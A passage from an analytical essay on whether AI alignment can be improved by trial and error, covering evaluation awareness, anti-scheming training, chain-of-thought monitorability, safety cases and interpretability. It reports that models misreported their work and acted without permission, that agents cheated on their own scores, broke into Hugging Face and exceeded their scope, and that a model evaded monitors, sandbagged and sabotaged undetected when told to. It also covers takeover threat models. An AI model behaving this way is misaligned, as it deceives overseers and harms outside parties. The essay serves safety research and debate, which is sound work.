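The early DARPA programme is also a poor test of open-ended research. Edward Feigenbaum, one of its beneficiaries, recalled that students of a handful of leaders were "in" and everybody else was out. In 1969 Marvin Minsky, one of those leaders, co-wrote a book that badly damaged interest in neural networks. So the programme gave researchers freedom, but it funded a narrow group and had no reliable evaluation, and its failure may owe more to these two flaws than to the freedom. Koch and Peterson's history makes a strong case that benchmarks sped up AI research by settling arguments quickly, but a weaker case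 that AI could have done without curiosity-driven work.

### The risk of a monoculture

Koch and Peterson praise the new system but also call the result a monoculture, by analogy with a farm that grows a single crop efficiently but loses diversity. In their data, the rate of papers on deep learning rose sharply in 2013, while the rates for rival methods stayed flat and their share of the field shrank.

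Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarks gave researchers an incentive to make small changes to the method that already held the record, because that was the safest way to get the best score. Papers in the 1990s often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, which rewarded methods that learned from little data. Tables that list only accuracy have largely replaced those plots. Companies also had a financial incentive to build larger networks, because the return was predictable. By Koch and Peterson's figures, the US government spent about $6 billion on AI research in 2022, while Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent at least $20 billion.

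They also write that between 2017 and 2021 there were essentially no major innovations in the design of neural networks. Gundlach's measurements partly support this, since the components added to the transformer after 2017 raised its exponent only from 0.089 to 0.093. But diffusion models became competitive in the same period, which shows that researchers could still succeed with an unusual idea if they could test it with few resources on a standard benchmark. It is much harder to succeed with an idea that takes years to reach a good score, and nobody can count how many such ideas researchers abandoned.

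Koch and Peterson expect other sciences to copy the approach, with mixed results. Protein folding suited it because the CASP contest already existed. In 2017 sociologists tried a similar contest, in which teams used data on thousands of American families to predict how the children's lives would turn out. Machine learning did poorly, which Koch and Peterson attribute to sparse data.

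## Whether alignment can be learned by trial and error

The sociologists' contest of 2017 is a reminder that trial and error does not suit every problem. It suited deep learning because four conditions held in most of the successful cases:

- Researchers agreed on a number to improve, such as top-5 error or the loss.
- They learned the result of a change within minutes or days.
- A failed experiment wasted computer time and harmed nobody.
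- The network did not behave differently because somebody was testing it.

Some alignment problems meet all four conditions. An AI agent can train a small model to be less sycophantic, score it and throw it away within an hour. Disagreements about alignment are mostly about how many of its problems are like this one.

### Measuring alignment

Alignment includes how a system behaves when nobody is checking. Tests cannot observe that directly, so researchers measure substitutes, some of which are good. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due about a month after its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the Wall Street Journal's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the new model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was not always honest with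 users about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, at times using outside tools that might be unsafe.

Testers found both faults before release and can check them against a record of the model's actions. OpenAI hopes to use the same base model for further training. Here trial and error worked for alignment much as it had for image recognition.

Alignment has no single number that summarises progress the way the loss does for text prediction. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass people, with perplexity as one measure of capability, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a model that always gives the right next token a probability of 10 percent has a perplexity of 10.

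OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that even this number is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI published. The proposal has no comparable number for safeguards. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

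Feedback on alignment is fast for common faults and slow for rare ones. If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate p could still be as high as the value at which such a clean record has a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 10,000 tests without a failure, a model's failure rate could still be 0.03 percent. At that rate, it could fail 30,000 times in 100 million tasks. That would matter little for a photo classifier, but it would matter a lot if each failure were a break-in. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble the tasks and that the model behaves the same way in both.

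### Models that recognise tests

In September 2025, Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, and OpenAI published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking instructions or deliberately doing badly on a test. On 26 kinds of test unlike the training examples, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent.

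The researchers then read o3's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, and found frequent remarks that the situation might be a test. Covert actions became more common when they edited the reasoning to remove such remarks and rarer when they added them. They could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the model recognising the tests.

A simple formula shows why this is so damaging to trial and error. Suppose a model recognises a share r of its tests, misbehaves at rate p in situations it takes to be real, and never misbehaves in those it takes to be tests. Then

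measured misbehaviour = (1 − r) × p

If p is 10 percent and r is 50 percent, the tests show a rate of 5 percent. If a change in training then raises r to 95 percent without changing p, the measured rate drops to 0.5 percent, and a researcher who keeps whatever improves the score will keep the change. The model is as dangerous as before, and the tests are less informative. This cannot happen with an image classifier, because the network has no separate behavior that appears only with real photographs.

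Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more when researchers suppressed its recognition of tests, which suggests that the problem is not confined to one company. Researchers can partly correct for it by looking for signs of recognition in the chain of thought, but those signs may disappear. According to a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, reasoning about oversight or feedback outside the task ("metagaming") may not stay legible in the chain of thought as training goes on.

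### Reasoning that became harder to monitor

That warning soon had a practical counterpart in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026. The model's system card reported a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor it through its chain of thought, as The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* noted.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to write anything incriminating there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. OpenAI found no sign that it was hiding messages in innocent-looking text.

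The same overview calls Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. Worse detection could in principle explain the drop, because a monitor that catches fewer violations also raises fewer flags. It is probably not the whole explanation, since Astra's evasion of monitors came when testers asked for it, and OpenAI also found in separate tests that Astra was better at staying within its authorised scope. Still, the developer is comparing two models with a monitor that works less well on the newer one.

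Engineering choices can make a model's reasoning harder to read. Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes data through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were more alarmed by the precedent than by Astra itself. They feared that other companies would copy and extend the technique until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard. Developers have always kept the designs that gave a lower loss for the same compute, and loss does not measure whether people can read the reasoning.

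Developers try not to reward a model for how its reasoning looks, because training could then remove suspicious words without removing the behaviour behind them. OpenAI did this accidentally when automated graders saw the chain of thought during part of the training of some recent models. It concluded that the damage to monitoring was negligible, and outside reviewers mostly agreed in Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

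### Who pays for a failure

A failed capability experiment wastes some of the developer's computer time. In July 2026, however, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so the failure harmed an outside party. According to Mowshowitz, Florida's attorney general later asked a court to halt ChatGPT's development until third parties had approved its safeguards.

OpenAI also suffered setbacks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models due for release, a longer hold on the largest planned run, and monitoring that adds an estimated 20 percent to the compute needed for the workloads it covers. Some safety research also stopped. In its August post on the new controls, OpenAI said that many workloads were still waiting for secure environments and that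 it was moving safety and alignment work there first. It paused training again in September.

OpenAI did learn from its failures. Before putting one model back into use, it replayed a small set of sessions in which the model had misbehaved, this time with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. Engineers also improved steam boilers by studying the ones that burst. When the boilers of the steamboat *Sultana* exploded in 1865, more than a thousand people died, but engineers were still alive to learn from the disaster. The four positions that follow disagree mainly about whether people could also learn from the worst AI failures.

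### Iteration on real systems

Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) argues that safety researchers need to work closely with the most capable models, because some problems appear only in those models and arguments made in advance are often wrong. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic, went further in *Why I'm Optimistic About Our Alignment Approach* (2022). He argued that people need only align a system about as good at research as they are, which could then work out how to align a superintelligence. People could supervise this work, he argued, because evaluating research is usually easier than producing it.

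OpenAI has adopted a version of this plan. Its *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 2026, lists the goal of building an automated researcher and "iterating with it on the alignment problem". Its *How we think about safety and alignment* says that developers should expand their tests as models gain abilities and act before risks fully materialise.

Leike's argument holds where evaluating a solution is easier than finding it. A computer can check a formal proof that took years to find. But evaluating an alignment method means testing a model, and a model that recognises tests can make a bad method look good. Automated researchers face the same problem, and Chen's agents sometimes cheated even on their own scores.

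The other weakness is that precautions can stop working from one generation of models to the next, as Mowshowitz argues in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. The Astra models support his point on a small scale. Monitoring worked less well on GPT-6 Astra than on Sol, and GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest than GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz adds that companies would face pressure to take people out of the loop even if alignment worked.

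Anthropic accepts that iteration may fail. *Core Views* describes scenarios in which alignment ranges from easy to nearly impossible, and says that in the worst of them Anthropic's job would be to show that the problem is unsolved and raise the alarm. Iteration is enough if dangerous failures first occur in milder forms that people notice. The break-ins and the dishonesty of 2026 came to light while people could still respond, but nobody can count the failures that have gone undetected.

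### Failures without a second try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares deny that the milder failures are a reliable guide. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that all testing happens on systems too weak to take control from humanity, while the methods have to work on the first system strong enough to do so. If the methods fail on that system, nobody will be left to correct them. They compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can't repair after launch.

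Yudkowsky had argued for theory in *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. It is a fictional conversation in a world that has rockets but no theory of gravity. A mathematician wants to know how fast to fire a cannonball so that it circles the Earth forever. Her critic thinks this is useless because nobody plans to fire cannonballs at the Moon. She replies that people who cannot answer this easier question have no idea where to point a rocket.

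The uranium bomb is the best historical support for this view. Its designers got it right without a full-scale test because they could trust their calculations, which relied on years of experiments with real uranium. Newton's laws also came long before rockets could reach space, but Carnot built his theory by thinking about engines that already existed. A theory of aligned AI developed without advanced AI to study would have to come before the technology, as Newton's laws did, but theory has mostly followed working systems in deep learning.

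MIRI worked on mathematical foundations for many years, but in 2024 it put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, which it thought very unlikely to succeed in time. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want governments to stop the development of superintelligence, and do not expect theorists to catch up with it.

The strongest reply to Yudkowsky and Soares is that there may be no single critical moment. If AI systems gain power gradually, and many systems of similar strength exist at once, people may have several chances to correct serious but non-fatal mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a capable system has reason to behave well until it can win. Evaluation awareness makes that answer more plausible than it was in 2018, but is far from proving it, because a system can recognise a test without having such a plan.

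### Interpretability in time

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants researchers to avoid the problem of tests by looking inside the model. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he describes a race between interpretability and model intelligence, and hopes that by 2027 researchers will have something like a brain scan that can reliably detect most problems. A model that behaves well because it has recognised a test should still contain signs that it did so, and researchers found such signs in Sonnet 4.5.

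Developers already use a cruder version. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI runs classifiers on a model's internal activity at every token and sends suspicious cases to automated investigators. Such a classifier can work without an explanation of the network, but it has to learn from known examples of misbehaviour, so nobody knows how well it would detect unfamiliar kinds.

A more radical objection is that the goal is impossible. Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues that a full explanation of a language model would be a set of rules that people can read. Those rules would amount to an expert system, the kind of program built from if-then rules in the 1980s. Because expert systems are weaker than language models, Cheng concludes that no such explanation can exist.

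The conclusion does not follow, because the weakness of the expert systems people managed to write doesn't show that every possible set of rules would be weak. Cheng also expects more of an explanation than anybody needs. Carnot's limit explains something important about every heat engine without describing what any one of them will do next, and a deception detector only has to get one property right. Cheng himself thinks partial interpretability is worthwhile.

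Timing is a better objection, because researchers can still explain only a small part of what a model does and Amodei's date is close. Existing tools are better at finding problems than at ruling them out.

### Guarantees for narrow questions

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), founded by Paul Christiano, who also led the 2017 work on human comparisons, looks for mathematical ways to estimate the rate of rare failures from a network's weights. Testing alone would take about three billion runs without a failure to show that the rate is below one in a billion. In 2024 ARC's Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton used very small transformers to compare ways of estimating the probability of outputs too rare to show up in random samples. Searching for inputs likely to produce the output worked best. A method that extrapolated from the network's internal activity did worse but still beat random sampling.

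The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has funded similar theoretical work since 2025 through its Alignment Project, which started with about £15 million. Its researchers also study debate, in which two AI systems argue before a weaker judge, and try to prove that honesty is the winning strategy. A 2025 safety case sketch by AISI researchers lists other conditions that must hold: training must make the system good at debate, the system must stay honest after training, and its users must be able to tolerate some errors. The mathematics helps less with these conditions than with showing that honesty wins.

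The weak point of the approach is that a theorem covers only its assumptions. In an earlier set of safety case sketches, Anthropic called a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety "probably infeasible" and aimed to bound the probability of catastrophe instead. The position is still attractive because it fits the record of earlier theory. Reverse-mode differentiation and muP succeeded by answering narrow questions, while VC theory's guarantee for every kind of data was too loose to use.

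The wider theory of deep learning may help less than hoped. Simon and colleagues count rigorous foundations for AI safety among the aims of learning mechanics, and they point out that a technology nobody can describe clearly is hard to regulate. But their theory predicts averages, which is not enough for alignment because alignment depends on exceptions. Even a perfect prediction of a model's average loss would not show whether the model lies once in a million answers.

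### Safety cases

Each position has implications for what a developer should have to show before continuing. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. A safety case is a structured argument for such a claim, backed by evidence, and industries such as aviation and nuclear power have long used them. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star".

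The guidelines cover alignment, containment and monitoring. According to the Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the requirements include removing training tasks that reward cheating, tracking whether models recognise tests, and setting a level of recognition that would block further progress. Developers should also keep the chain of thought hidden from automated graders and store agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them. Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes the procedure. A colleague who did not help write the case writes a dissent looking for flaws in it, and any one of the senior leaders who review the case can veto the run. If nobody answers an urgent alert in time, training stops automatically. After a serious incident, researchers run ablations to find the cause, and the company publishes the results.

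A safety case for a training run can rest on three kinds of claim, which need very different amounts of understanding.

| Claim | What the developer must know | Evidence in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot get out | Where the isolation has holes | OpenAI has its strongest models attack the system to find them |
| Somebody would notice | That monitors can see what the model is doing | Astra sometimes evaded them when told to |
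| The model would not try | That good behaviour in tests carries over to real situations | OpenAI says it cannot yet fully rely on this during research |

The claim about containment needs only ordinary security engineering and no theory of deep learning, so it is unsurprising that OpenAI relies on it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, after the company had introduced safety cases, says that the responsible approach is to train frontier models with no live internet access. But people want models that can use the internet, and the same post says that alignment matters more as a model's access widens. The September guidelines cover only training. A case for releasing the model would have to rely much more on the claim that it would not try, which is the least understood part.

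OpenAI admits that it will be hard to make its safety cases as rigorous as those for aircraft, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. An aircraft engineer can load a wing on the ground and calculate from the results how it will behave at speeds nobody has flown, but an AI developer has no comparable way to calculate how a model will behave in situations that weren't tested.

Safety specialists outside the field have criticised its efforts. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) judge alignment researchers' safety cases by the standards of established safety engineering and find serious limitations. Their case study is deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to be aligned. Mowshowitz praises OpenAI's guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about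 any approach that lists known risks, and wants an attempt at misbehaviour to count as an incident even if the safeguards stop it. This is sensible, because developers can learn from a blocked attempt without the harm a successful one could cause.

OpenAI wrote the September guidelines for itself, and its November proposal leaves open how rules would be enforced and what role governments would play. In the proposal, OpenAI cites the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for common standards. InfoCom reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of new models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any security incident. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027.

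### Which lessons from history carry over

AlexNet and the transformer worked before anyone could explain why, so the lack of a theory does not prove that an alignment method will fail. The alignment method used to train InstructGPT also worked without a full explanation.

The success of many unexplained methods doesn't mean that an unexplained alignment method will keep working, especially where tests differ from reality. The ten cases became famous because they succeeded, and nearly all were judged by performance on data much like the training data. History directly supports trial and error for problems that meet the four conditions, such as visible dishonesty or sycophancy, but none of the older cases is a precedent for a model that can recognise its tests.

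The claim that theory does best on narrow questions is based on only a few examples. It is a reason to fund work like ARC's, though estimating the chance of a rare disaster may be much harder than finding how a learning rate scales with network width.

The analogies to steam engines, rockets and space probes each capture one feature of the problem. Cheng cites Watt and Edison to argue that practice may permanently outpace theory, but thermodynamics later explained the steam engine. Yudkowsky's rocket analogy illustrates what it would mean to lack a basic theory, but does not show that alignment needs one. A better analogy would not settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about AI systems. Evidence on whether weak and strong models fail in similar ways would bear on it directly.

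Santurkar's team refuted the original explanation of batch normalization about three years after it was published, and Hoffmann's team corrected Kaplan's rule after two. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra about a month after GPT-6 Astra. Unless AI speeds up explaining models as much as building them, developers will release many successors to a model before anyone understands it.
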